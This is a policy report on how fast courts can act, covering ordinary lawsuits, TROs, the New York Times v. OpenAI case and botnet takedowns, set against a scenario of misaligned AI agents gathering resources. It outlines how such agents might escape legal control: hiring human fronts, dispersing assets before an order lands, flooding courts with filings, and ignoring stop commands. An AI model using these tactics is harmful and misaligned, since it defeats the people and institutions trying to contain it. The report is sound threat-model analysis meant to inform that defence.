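# Court timelines and emergency legal remedies in a contest between an AI and human institutions

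## The question, and the two speeds at which courts work

Courts work at two different speeds. An ordinary civil lawsuit, in which one party asks a court to rule that another has wronged it, can last for years. An emergency remedy is an order that a judge makes early in a dispute, sometimes before the lawsuit has formally begun, to stop someone from moving money or doing harm while the case is open. A judge can sign such an order within days, and occasionally within hours.

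Both speeds bear on the AI safety question of what courts could do about an AI system that gathers resources against the wishes of the people around it. Such a system might act much faster than any judge, but it might also depend on judges, because a lease or a debt is worth little if no court will enforce it.

### The scenario and two rival claims

This report considers a scenario with a large number of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks and act on the world with little supervision. Each is roughly as capable as a competent professional but works much faster. The agents are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers and users do not want. To make progress toward those goals, they need money, computing power and contracts, which people are trying to keep them from getting.

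*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) considers a stronger version, with agents that outperform people at most valuable work. Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, expects such agents to become "consumers of law" that buy data under contract, license patents and sue when a supplier fails to deliver. But an AI has no legal personhood (the capacity to hold rights and duties in its own name) and no standing (the right to bring a particular claim), so it could not sue in its own name. Kolt notes that an agent can instead hire a human to act for it, and websites already offer people for hire to AI agents.

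Kolt lists sanctions that the law might apply to agents that break it, such as disabling them, banning them from certain activities and confiscating their assets, but doubts that these would work. Developers may not want to build in sanctions that lose them business, people may be unable to switch off agents more capable than themselves, and nobody knows whether the threat of sanctions would deter an AI. The concern about switching agents off is weaker in this scenario, where their advantage is speed and number. Deterrence also matters less than it seems, because a bank can block an account whether or not its user fears punishment.

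One claim about this contest is that courts mainly slow the AI down. An agent can draft a contract in seconds, but if the other side takes the money and never delivers the servers, the remedy is a lawsuit, and thinking faster does not bring the trial date forward. Running more agents helps little, because ten thousand agents filing complaints through hired humans all join the queue for the same judges. On this view, an AI that wants property it can keep has to wait like everyone else, and people can use that time.

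The weak point is that the AI may not need the courts. An AI that steals assets will not sue for title to them, and one that deals only with suppliers who want repeat business will seldom have to enforce a contract. Delay also affects people who sue the company behind the agents, who wait just as long.

The rival claim is that courts are mainly a quick defence for people. A judge can forbid a transfer the same day, and an intermediary can block it without the AI's consent. An intermediary is a bank, exchange, domain registry, cloud provider or similar firm that can carry out an order against someone else. But first somebody must notice the problem, a lawyer must assemble evidence, and a judge must be free to read it, and the intermediary must still have something to block. A company fronting for the agents could also ask a judge for an emergency order forbidding a cloud provider from cutting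 them off.

### How an ordinary lawsuit runs

A federal civil case in the United States begins when the plaintiff files a complaint and formally delivers it to the defendant, a step called service. The defendant then generally has 21 days to answer, according to the U.S. Courts guide for journalists; the federal government has 60 or 90. A defendant may first move to dismiss the case, typically by arguing that the court has no authority over it, that service was defective, that the complaint states no claim the law recognises, or that the plaintiff lacks standing. If an AI sued in its own name, the court would probably dismiss the case at this stage.

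If the case survives, the judge holds a conference and sets a schedule for discovery, in which each side must disclose evidence to the other. The parties hand over documents, and lawyers question witnesses under oath in depositions. The judge settles any disputes over what must be disclosed. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that no disputed fact requires one. Judges encourage settlement to avoid "the expense and delay of having a trial," according to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*. The overwhelming majority of cases end before trial. In the rest, a jury of six to twelve people, or a judge alone, decides whether the plaintiff's account is more likely true than not. The whole process sometimes takes years, according to the National Women's Law Center's *Civil Litigation Process*, and the loser may still appeal.

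A winner then has to collect. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reproduced in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)* (2026) by Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, the winner usually enforces a money judgment through a writ of execution and may question anyone, including the loser, to find the assets. If a judgment requires the loser to do something and the loser refuses, Rule 70 lets the court appoint someone else to do it at the loser's expense or, for property within the district, transfer the title itself. The court can take either step without the loser's cooperation.

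AI can speed up part of this for either side, by drafting a complaint or reading a million disclosed documents in a night. It can do little about the 21 days, witnesses' schedules or the judge's other cases, so these would hold a fast AI to a human pace.

### Emergency orders in US federal courts

The fastest order is the temporary restraining order, or TRO. Under Rule 65, a judge may grant one *ex parte*, without the other side present or notified, on two conditions. First, the applicant must swear to specific facts clearly showing that immediate and irreparable harm will occur before the other side can be heard. Harm is irreparable if a later award of money could not compensate for it. Second, the applicant's lawyer must certify in writing any efforts to give notice and why the court should not require it.

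A temporary restraining order (TRO) granted without notice must state the date and hour it was issued. It expires after 14 days at most, unless the judge extends it for up to the same period for good cause or the other side agrees to a longer extension. The other side can ask the judge to dissolve the order after giving two days' notice, or less if the judge allows. Rule 65 limits how long the order lasts but sets no deadline for granting or refusing one, so how quickly a judge rules depends on the judge and the quality of the papers.

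A TRO covers the period before a judge rules on a preliminary injunction, an order that forbids or requires conduct until the court decides the case. A judge may grant a preliminary injunction only after notice to the other side, and it has no fixed expiration date. If the judge issued the TRO without notice, the judge must hear the request for a preliminary injunction at the earliest possible time, ahead of nearly all other matters. The judge can also move the trial up and combine it with that hearing, so the full case is sometimes decided sooner.

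What the applicant must prove comes from a Supreme Court case about whales, *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), which Justia publishes in full. A plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction must show four things, and judges generally ask for the same before they grant a TRO:

1. The plaintiff is likely to win the case in the end.
2. The plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
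3. The balance of equities, roughly the hardship to each side, favours the plaintiff.
4. The injunction is in the public interest.

Environmental groups had won limits on the US Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California by arguing that it injured marine mammals. The appeals court had asked only whether irreparable harm was possible. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, called that test too lenient and required that the harm be likely. The groups lost on the other factors anyway, because the Court held that the need for a trained fleet plainly outweighed the harm they feared. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, favoured a sliding scale, on which a very strong legal case could make up for less certain harm.

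A company that is already losing money will have little trouble meeting the second factor, at least if it can show that it will never get the money back. Someone who fears what an AI system may do next year will find it much harder, but forecasts can still count as evidence. The Court faulted the lower courts for dismissing senior naval officers' predictions about the effect on training as speculative. The Court was deferring to the military there, however, and the same reasoning could defeat an injunction against an AI system that the armed forces said they needed.

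A judge who decides quickly on one side's evidence will sometimes get it wrong, so Rule 65 requires the applicant to give security, a sum the judge considers proper to compensate anyone wrongly restrained by the order. The federal government is exempt. *H.R. 1 Limitation on Enforcement of Contempt Orders* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) reports that, despite the rule's wording, courts often ask other applicants for no security, or a nominal amount, when they find that a mistaken order would do the defendant no harm. An applicant who wants to freeze a large fund cannot count on the security being waived or nominal.

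### Who has to obey, and who can suspend the order

An injunction or TRO binds the parties, their officers, employees, agents and lawyers, and anyone else in "active concert or participation" with them, if they have actual notice of it. An AI cannot be a party, so the order has to name the people and firms around it. The order must also describe in reasonable detail what it forbids, which is hard when the applicant does not yet know what the AI agents are doing.

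Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), federal judges also may not make an injunction against a government policy broader than necessary to give the parties complete relief (Congressional Research Service, *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA*, 2026). If a company that ran such agents won an injunction against a new AI rule, that would not by itself lift the rule for every other company.

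Disobeying a court order is contempt of court. The Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Court Orders Against the Executive Branch* (2025) distinguishes civil contempt, which uses fines or imprisonment to force compliance or compensates those harmed by the disobedience, from criminal contempt, which punishes it. The US Marshals Service, an agency within the Department of Justice, makes the arrests. Fines and prison have no effect on software, so a court would act against the agents through people it can fine or imprison, such as a bank manager or data-centre operator who has read the order.

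The losing side can ask a court, usually a higher one, for a stay, which suspends another order. Parties who ask the Supreme Court for a stay often want it to pause a lower court's injunction while they appeal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The "Interim Docket" or "Shadow Docket"* (2026). A stay can gain time even for a party whose application later fails, as a dispute over foreign aid shows. On 13 February 2025 a federal judge in Washington granted a TRO that barred the State Department from suspending certain aid funds. On 25 February the judge ordered the government to pay certain sums by 11:59 p.m. the next day. Shortly before that deadline Chief Justice Roberts stayed the order. The full Court refused the government's request on 5 March, but the stay had already given the government an extra week. The original deadline had passed, and the justices told the judge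 to clarify what the government now had to do.

### The English test

English judges apply a different test, which the House of Lords laid down in *American Cyanamid* in 1975 and Lord Justice Arnold (2025) restates in *AstraZeneca AB & Anor v Glenmark Pharmaceuticals Europe Limited*. The claimant must first show a serious question to be tried, which means a real prospect of success and is easier to meet than the American "likely". The judge then asks whether money could compensate the claimant if the injunction were refused and the claimant later won, and then whether it could compensate the defendant in the opposite case. If the answers are doubtful, the judge weighs the balance of convenience and, if all else is even, tends to leave things as they are. Money counts as an adequate remedy for the claimant only if the defendant could pay it. A defendant whose funds an AI can disperse in a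 day would struggle to show that it could pay, which helps the claimant's case for an injunction.

The English procedure can be very quick. Under *The Civil Procedure (Amendment) Rules 2025*, from the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, a judge may make an order before a claim exists if the matter is urgent, and without notice to the other side if there is good reason. The applicant should file the papers at least two hours before the hearing where possible. The applicant normally promises to pay for any damage the order wrongly causes. The order must name a date on which the other side can be heard.

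AstraZeneca's dispute with Glenmark, a maker of generic drugs, ran at both speeds at once. Glenmark sued in December 2023 to revoke the legal protection on AstraZeneca's diabetes drug dapagliflozin, and the trial began in March 2025. On 6 March, days before the trial, AstraZeneca applied for an injunction to keep Glenmark's version off the market until the court had ruled and settled its final order. The judge refused on 28 March, and the Court of Appeal allowed AstraZeneca's appeal on 9 April, 34 days after the application. The wait did AstraZeneca little damage, because Glenmark had given notice of its launch and promised the court not to sell in the meantime. The court later allowed Glenmark to send wholesalers about 175,000 packs already loaded on lorries, on terms that the wholesalers would not resell them. A misaligned AI would have no reason to announce its plans or to wait for the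 court's decision.

### The time budget

Whether an emergency order helps depends on more than the judge. The useful quantity is the time budget, the sum of four delays counted from the moment the loss begins:

T = detection + preparation + order + compliance

Detection is the time until someone notices, preparation is the time spent on the evidence and legal papers, order is the time the judge takes, and compliance is the time until an intermediary or someone else carries out the order. An order protects only what is still within reach at time T. If a sum H is at risk and leaves at a steady rate r, the amount left to protect is H − r × T, or zero if that figure is negative.

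Suppose an account holds $100 million and a misaligned agent starts to empty it. The owner notices after 12 hours. Lawyers need 24 hours to prepare, the judge takes 12, and the bank needs 4 to block the account, so T is 52 hours. If $1 million leaves each hour, $48 million remains when the block takes effect. At $10 million an hour, the account is empty after 10 hours, two hours before the owner notices.

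If the judge takes 6 hours instead of 12, T falls to 46. The table adds a middle rate of $2 million an hour.

| Rate of loss (invented) | Account empty after | Left if T = 52 hours | Left if T = 46 hours | Gain from the faster judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million an hour | 100 hours | $48 million | $54 million | $6 million |
| $2 million an hour | 50 hours | nothing | $8 million | $8 million |
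| $10 million an hour | 10 hours | nothing | nothing | nothing |

With these figures, the faster judge saves the most money, about $11.5 million, when it leaves at a little over $1.9 million an hour and the slower order would arrive just as the account emptied. At $10 million an hour, an instant decision or instant detection would save nothing, because the other three delays would still total 40 hours in either case. The owner would keep some of the money only if detection, preparation, the order and compliance together took less than ten hours, or if the bank blocked suspicious transfers without waiting for an order. Cutting six hours from the lawyers' preparation would save as much as cutting six hours from the judge's time, and there are more hours of preparation to cut.

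The formula simplifies real cases. Lawyers can start drafting before anyone knows the full extent of a loss, so the delays overlap. The rate can also change. An agent that learns of a pending application can speed up, which is the practical argument for hearing such applications without notice. A freezing order, which stops a defendant and those holding its property from moving assets before judgment, might still catch money that has moved to another bank or exchange. Some losses happen all at once, as when a secret is published and cannot be recalled.

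An applicant can also try to avoid losses during the court's delay by applying before they begin. But *Winter* requires proof that harm is likely, which is harder to provide the earlier the application is made, and an applicant who waits for that proof may have nothing left to protect.

This report tracks the same five things in each case below, as far as the dates allow: when someone noticed the problem, when they went to court, when a judge signed an order, when someone carried it out, and how much the order could still affect by then.

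## The years-long lawsuit of The New York Times against OpenAI

On 27 December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copying its articles to train AI models. Nearly three years later, no judge or jury has decided whether the copying was lawful. The main dispute is over fair use, a doctrine of US copyright law that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Courts weigh factors such as the purpose of the copying and whether the result takes sales from the original.

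The case shows in unusual detail what happens when a technology changes faster than a court can rule on it, although it does not involve a misaligned AI.

### Where the time went

The parties spent most of the first 15 months disputing which claims could proceed. In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case, according to the company's own chronology, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. On 26 March 2025, Judge Sidney Stein dismissed some claims but let the main copyright claims go ahead, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Copyright Claims Advance in OpenAI Lawsuit* (2025) reports. The following month, a dozen similar cases, including one from the Authors Guild, were brought together in Stein's Manhattan court, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026).

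Discovery took most of the next year and a half, though it had begun while the motion to dismiss was pending. The most contested issue was access to ChatGPT users' conversations, which might show the model reproducing articles. OpenAI says the Times demanded 1.4 billion of them in May 2025. In November, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles evidence disputes, ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million with users' identities removed. OpenAI asked for a pause, was denied, appealed to Stein and complied after he ruled. OpenAI's expert then searched the 20 million conversations and found 24 verbatim reproductions, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, from the marketing news site PPC Land. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs and parts of its president's journal (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for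 OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

The parties caused some of the delay themselves. That same month Stein granted their joint request to move the deadline for the last summary judgment briefs from 16 October to 6 November, according to *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI copyright cases. The schedules in most cases of this kind had already had at least one extension.

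On 4 September 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and the news publishers all asked Stein to rule without a trial. On 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, including publishers' associations, technology lobbies and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. Briefing in the authors' companion case was complete by 24 November, but the court had not yet scheduled a hearing (Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge*, 2026). Any trial would probably come in 2027, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), and the loser could then appeal.

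A faster litigant could have filed its briefs early and asked for no extensions, but that would have saved only weeks out of nearly three years.

The Times was also slow to take steps that didn't require a court order. In March 2023 OpenAI announced a tool that let ChatGPT read web pages, and explained how a site could block it by adding two lines to a text file. According to OpenAI's brief, as reported by PPC Land, Times employees discussed the announcement nine days later, but the paper did not fully block the tool until April 2024. A court order could not have done much about the older copying, because OpenAI had trained its earlier models before the Times sued.

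### The argument that delay favours the industry

In *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (2026), Georgetown law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues that this slowness can decide cases as well as postpone them. The paper compares the Times docket, the court's numbered list of filings and orders, with Anthropic's growth. In the first months of 2026, the docket went from entry 1,082, a request for some of Microsoft's chatbot logs, to entry 1,266, a letter about questioning an expert. In the first three months, Anthropic's annualized revenue roughly doubled, from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion.

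The comparison is vivid but loose, because Anthropic is not a party to the Times case and a docket can grow by hundreds of entries without getting much closer to a ruling. By 4 September the docket had reached entry 1,496, OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). Still, Anthropic also trains models on copyrighted text, so the unanswered legal question remained a risk to its business while that business doubled.

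Wilf-Townsend argues that most of the important legal questions about AI are close, so a judge could write a plausible opinion for either side. While the case is pending, companies invest and customers build their work around the technology. In 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend more on AI infrastructure than Argentina's yearly economic output. A judge who could have ruled against a small industry in 2023 must then consider what the same ruling would do to a very large one. Few judges want to cause that much damage over a close question, so the delay makes a ruling in the industry's favor more likely.

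The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), submitted to Stein, urges the court to accept training as fair use. It warns that a contrary ruling would threaten national security and disadvantage American companies against foreign rivals. It cites an OpenAI model's disproof of a geometry conjecture as one of the benefits of AI. That result did not exist when the Times sued, so the delay gave OpenAI's side new evidence. The evidence is legally relevant because the Supreme Court has allowed judges to consider the public benefits of copying when they assess fair use. A judge who gives it weight may be applying the law as written, without fearing the economic consequences.

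Courts have ruled against an AI developer at least once. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld Thomson Reuters' victory over Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing search tool (Authors Alliance, *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, 2026). It was the first US appeals court to rule on whether AI training can be fair use. Ross lost even though it had told the judges that fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security (Bloomberg Law, *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case*, 2026). But Ross was already bankrupt and its technology was a niche product (Sag, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, 2025). Hardly anyone relied on it, so Wilf-Townsend would have expected the judges to feel free to rule against it.

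A ruling about Meta is harder to reconcile with the theory. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the thin evidence the plaintiffs had presented, but he also wrote that AI developers would generally need to pay copyright holders for training material. He wrote this in a case against one of the richest companies in the industry, well after the boom had begun. Meta paid nothing, however, because it had won, and the Department of Justice is now urging Stein to reject Chhabria's reasoning.

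The theory also has to allow for remedies short of a ban. Authors who sued Anthropic won a $1.5 billion settlement in September 2025, after Judge William Alsup found that training was fair use but that the company might have to pay for keeping pirated books. Wilf-Townsend treats that narrow ruling as a sign of judges' reluctance. The settlement also shows that a developer can pay that much and keep growing. A judge who doubts that training is lawful could make the industry pay for licences without shutting it down.

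Reliance on a system probably matters most when the only useful remedy is to switch it off, and people may well want that remedy against a misaligned AI. If hospitals and payroll firms had come to depend on the agents by the time a lawsuit ended, a judge would have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and causing an immediate, visible disruption. None of the copyright rulings involved that situation. They also can't show how much delay has affected judges so far, because a judge who simply found the fair use argument convincing would have ruled the same way.

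### How long civil cases take

The Times case is about as slow as the typical case that reaches trial in its court. In the Southern District of New York, which covers Manhattan, the median wait from filing to a civil trial was 38.4 months in the year to June 2026. The Times case will reach that age in March 2027. The figures below come from U.S. Courts' *Judicial Caseload Profile* and *Comparison of Districts Within the First Circuit*, the companion tables for the other circuits, and, for England and Wales, the Law Gazette.

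| Court | Period | Median time from filing to civil trial |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Virginia | Year to June 2026 | 18.8 months |
| Northern California | Year to June 2026 | 29.9 months |
| All US federal district courts | Year to June 2026 | 33.7 months |
| Southern New York | Year to June 2026 | 38.4 months |
| Eastern California | Year to June 2026 | 73.3 months |
| England and Wales, larger county court claims | April to June 2026 | 55.9 weeks (about 13 months) |

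These medians describe a tiny share of lawsuits. In the year to September 2025, federal courts closed 355,243 civil cases of the kinds covered by U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated*, and only 1,462 of them, about 0.4 percent, ended during trial. Northern Florida lowers that share because it closed 148,428 of the cases, only nine of them during trial. Without Northern Florida, the share is 0.7 percent. Most plaintiffs' cases end much sooner than the table suggests, because they settle, drop the case or lose early. The median for all civil cases, whether or not they reached trial, was 6.9 months in the year to June 2026.

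With so few trials, a district's median can change sharply. In the Eastern District of California, only 20 of the cases closed in the year to September 2025 ended during trial, and their median was 50.5 months. Nine months later, the district's median wait for trial was 73.3 months. The two figures are counted slightly differently, but a few old cases could account for much of the gap.

The median times to trial leave out some of the slowest cases, because they include only cases that have reached trial. In June 2026, nearly a quarter of the civil cases open in Southern New York were more than three years old. The medians also exclude the time spent on appeals and on collecting the money after a win, and they don't cover emergency orders.

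For a creditor, the wait for trial in England matters less than how often courts give judgment without one. Courts in England and Wales issued 368,000 judgments between April and June 2026, and 94 percent were default judgments, which a claimant can usually get without a trial when the defendant does not respond. Only 12,000 claims went to trial in the same period. The larger claims among them waited a mean of 69.1 weeks, according to Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court*. That is well above the median of 55.9 weeks, so a minority of claimants waited far longer than the median.

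### Who bears the cost of delay

Delay hurts the side that needs a court to change the status quo. The Times needs a ruling to stop OpenAI from using its articles or to make it pay for that use, and OpenAI can keep selling ChatGPT until the court rules.

Music publishers suing Anthropic over song lyrics are in the same position as the Times. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee refused them a preliminary injunction because they had not shown irreparable harm (Brittain, 2025). She said they were asking her to define a market for training licences before anyone had settled whether developers needed one. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I* listed the hearing on that question for 21 October 2026, 19 months after her ruling, though an earlier schedule had put it in July. Anthropic could carry on as before during those months without winning any ruling.

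Wilf-Townsend concludes that nobody can tell in advance who will benefit from slow courts. In many disputes, though, one can make a good guess from who currently has the money or the permission. In Wilf-Townsend's own example, the US Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic was the side that needed a change, so a three-year case would have hurt it badly if a judge had not quickly granted an injunction.

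The faster an AI can grow its money, the more it loses by waiting for a court. Suppose a company fronting for misaligned AI agents sells $1 million of software and has to sue because the customer refuses to pay. If the customer fights the case in Southern New York, the trial might come 38.4 months later. If the agents could have doubled the money every six months, an invented rate, the $1 million would have grown to about $84 million by then, and a judgment for $1 million plus ordinary interest would replace very little of that. In Eastern Virginia, at 18.8 months, it would have grown to about $9 million.

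The agents could avoid much of this loss. They could ask for payment in advance, or write contracts that send disputes to a fast court or a private arbitrator. They could also sell to many small customers, some of whom would ignore a lawsuit and lose by default. Courts would slow the agents most in large, contested deals with customers who could afford lawyers.

If the agents instead already hold the million and its owner wants it back, the owner waits 38 months for a trial while the agents use the money. At the same invented rate, the agents could lose the case, repay the million with interest and still keep more than $80 million, unless the court also made them give up their profits.

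The same reasoning applies to computing power. If a cloud provider has locked the agents out, their company must persuade a judge to restore access, and every month of delay helps the people trying to contain them. If the agents have copied themselves onto servers that their own company owns, those people have to wait for the court instead. Ordinary court delay therefore favours whichever side moved first, and a fast AI can often move first. An emergency order is the main way a court can remove that advantage before trial.

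Maintaining the status quo during a lawsuit still burdens the defendant. OpenAI has had to pay lawyers for three years and hand over its users' conversations and parts of its president's journal. If it loses, it may owe damages for a longer period of copying. A misaligned AI might care less about these burdens, especially if it expected to be beyond the court's reach by the time of the judgment.

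### When a judge hurries the trial

A judge who refuses an emergency order can still shorten the wait for trial. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company in federal court in August 2024 and in November asked for a preliminary injunction to stop it from becoming a for-profit business. On 4 March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused, finding that Musk had not shown he was likely to win, but she offered an early trial of the central claim. She later scheduled the trial for spring 2026, about 20 months after Musk sued, compared with a district median of 29.9 months.

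The faster schedule did not stop OpenAI from completing a revised version of its restructuring in October 2025, months before the trial date. A court can sometimes undo a corporate reorganisation, but it's much harder to undo a transfer of money that has since passed through a hundred accounts. An early trial would therefore be a poor substitute for an injunction against an AI that acts quickly.

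Alsup moved faster still in the authors' case against Anthropic. The authors sued in August 2024, and he ruled on fair use ten months later. When Anthropic asked him to pause the case while it appealed, he refused and said that the company "has refused to come clean" about which pirated books it had used, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Denied Bid to Delay Groundbreaking AI Copyright Trial*. Anthropic settled in September 2025. The Times sued eight months before the authors did and still has no ruling on fair use. The legal question was much the same, so a large part of the delay in the Times case must come from how the judge and the parties ran it. Wilf-Townsend similarly argues that judges already have tools to speed up such cases and could value an early answer more highly than a fuller record.

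### Whether AI-drafted filings are lengthening the queue

AI could also slow the courts down by making lawsuits easier to write. It has already given judges extra work. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred court decisions that dealt with invented citations and other AI fabrications. AI can generate a false citation in seconds, but a clerk or an opposing lawyer then has to search for the nonexistent case.

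The evidence that such filings have made everyone else wait longer is much weaker. Combined civil and criminal filings in US federal district courts rose by 18.8 percent to 458,756 in the year to June 2026, according to U.S. Courts. Over the same year, the median wait for a civil trial fell slightly, from 34.1 months to 33.7. In England and Wales, Legal Futures reports a record number of county court claims, and defended claims rose by 15 percent, yet the median wait for a trial of the larger claims fell by about six weeks.

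AI may explain little of the rise in federal filings. The tables do not record how complaints were drafted, and the increase varied widely by district. Filings rose by 83.8 percent in the Eastern District of California but by 9.4 percent in the Northern District, which includes San Francisco and Silicon Valley. People in both districts can use the same chatbots, so local causes must account for most of that difference.

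The wait for trial is also a late indicator. A typical case tried in early 2026 began in 2023, before AI could draft a competent complaint with little help, so any effect of better drafting on trial dates may not show up for another year or two. The number of open cases should react sooner. It rose from 513,303 to 573,133 in the year to June 2026, which is consistent with a growing queue, whatever the cause.

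Misaligned agents that already held disputed assets might have a reason to lengthen the court queue. They could delay the trial over those assets by hiring people to file thousands of plausible lawsuits. Judges could respond by dismissing weak cases early and penalising the people who signed them, though someone would still have to read enough of each case to tell whether it was weak. Urgent applications would be delayed less than trials, because judges can hear them out of turn.

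## Court-ordered takedowns of botnets

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that someone controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. The controller can use it to send spam, steal passwords or flood a website with traffic until the site fails. Since 2010, companies and governments have repeatedly asked US judges for emergency orders against botnets and similar criminal services, often without knowing who ran them.

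Botnet takedown cases are a close precedent for a court order against harmful software whose operator nobody can find. The plaintiff sues "John Doe", the placeholder American courts use for an unknown person, and asks for an order that intermediaries can carry out without the defendant's help. Courts have also issued orders against unknown holders of stolen cryptocurrency.

People trying to stop misaligned AI agents might face the same difficulty. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how the AI company Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion in July 2026 without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

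An ordinary botnet depends on commands from a person, so cutting that link leaves the hijacked computers with little to do. The comparison with AI is limited because agents that make their own plans could carry on without the link. Perez warns that stopping such a system at one point may leave it running elsewhere.

### Waledac, February 2010

Waledac was one of the ten largest botnets in the United States and a major source of spam. Its infected computers found their controllers partly by looking up certain domains, most ending in .com. VeriSign runs the .com registry, the master list that tells computers where to find each .com domain. If VeriSign disables a domain, computers that look it up get no answer, wherever the controller's server is. Microsoft therefore did not need to find the server or the people running it to block these lookups.

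Microsoft lawyer Cranton (2010) reports in *Cracking Down on Botnets* that the investigation of the Waledac botnet took months. In one stretch of December 2009, Microsoft counted about 651 million attempts by Waledac to send spam to Hotmail accounts. It then filed a sealed complaint in Virginia against 27 John Does and asked for a temporary restraining order *ex parte*, meaning without notice to the defendants. Secrecy is needed because defendants who receive notice can move the botnet and destroy evidence, according to *DNS Abuse*, a set of slides from ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names.

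A judge signed the temporary restraining order on 22 February 2010, the day Microsoft filed. *Microsoft tackles Waledac* (Martin, 2010) reports that the order forced VeriSign to cut off 277 domains. Nobody had accused VeriSign of wrongdoing. Plaintiffs in these cases commonly rely on the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts issue orders needed to make their rulings effective, including orders to firms that are not parties to the case.

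Three days later, Cranton reported that the operation had shut down connections to the vast majority of the infected computers. The order was not enough by itself, because Waledac's computers could also pass commands directly to one another, which no registry could prevent. Microsoft and outside researchers disrupted that channel by technical means.

Microsoft could safely notify the defendants once the domains were disabled. None of them came to court, but they evidently knew about the case. According to Microsoft's *R.I.P. Waledac* (2010), they tried to knock the company's law firm offline and threatened one of the researchers. A preliminary injunction kept the domains disabled after the TRO, and on 27 October the court gave Microsoft ownership of them by default judgment. The final ruling took eight months, but the delay mattered little because the domains were already disabled.

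The botnet was still inactive in September 2011. Cleaning the infected computers went much more slowly, because the order did not affect the software on them. At the end of August, Microsoft could still see more than 58,000 infected internet addresses, down from nearly 64,000 five weeks earlier. A likely successor, Kelihos, appeared within months, and Microsoft went back to court against it that same September.

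The ABA Journal's *Wielding Sealed TRO, Microsoft Shuts Down 270+ Web Addresses* described Microsoft's use of a sealed temporary restraining order as reportedly the first of its kind, but the tactic has since become routine. In 2025, Google used a sealed *ex parte* application against BadBox 2.0, a botnet of over ten million devices, according to the court's *Preliminary Injunction Order*. Google sued under the federal laws against computer hacking and racketeering.

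### Coreflood and the stop command

The Coreflood botnet stole banking passwords and other private data. By 2008 it had infected about 378,000 PCs, including computers at hospitals and government agencies, according to Krebs on Security (2011). On 11 April 2011 the US government filed a civil complaint in Connecticut against 13 unidentified defendants. The court granted a temporary restraining order the next day, and the government seized 29 domains and five command servers under separate warrants.

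The judge let the government replace the servers with its own because switching them off would have left Coreflood running on the infected computers. Each infected computer regularly sent a signal, called a beacon, to request instructions. When a beacon came from a computer in the United States, the substitute server sent back a command to stop Coreflood. The program started again whenever the computer restarted, so the server had to keep repeating the command.

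The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) reports that daily beacons from US computers fell by nearly 90 percent between 13 and 22 April. Beacons from abroad fell by more than 75 percent, although the servers sent no stop command to computers outside the US.

The department cited the gap as evidence that the order worked. The large fall abroad suggests that much of the benefit had other causes. Coreflood could no longer update itself, so antivirus companies could finally recognise its latest versions. Owners may also have disconnected or cleaned their computers after warnings, which had reached more victims in the United States. Beacons are also a rough measure of how many computers are infected, because a computer that restarts several times a day sends several beacons.

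The stop command gave victims time. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. Because the program was no longer running, hospital staff could investigate and repair the damage without first having to stop the loss of data.

The method worked partly because Coreflood was old. Many newer botnets check that a command comes from their controllers, as Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) points out. A court can authorise someone to send AI agents a stop command, but the command will achieve nothing if the agents can ignore it.

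Perez found some support for this worry in a study of 1,213 incidents of AI harm, which two language models had classified. When someone could in principle have stopped an agentic system but nobody did, the missing element was mostly technical, while for economic and informational harms it was mostly legal or institutional. Faster courts would therefore help mainly with economic and informational harms.

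### Recoveries after a takedown

TrickBot, a botnet that helped criminals install ransomware, shows how hard it is to keep a determined operator offline. In October 2020 a federal court in Virginia let Microsoft and its partners disable TrickBot's servers and block its operators from buying or leasing more. Microsoft reported that 62 of the 69 servers first identified had been disabled by 18 October. The operators tried to add 59 more, and Microsoft and its partners disabled 58 of them.

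TrickBot survived the removal of 120 of its 128 servers. In February 2021, the security company Check Point ranked it the most widespread malware in the world, probably in part because police had taken down its rival Emotet the month before. People would probably want the same court order against a misaligned AI, banning hosting companies from leasing it new servers, but a company can obey only if it recognises the customer as the AI.

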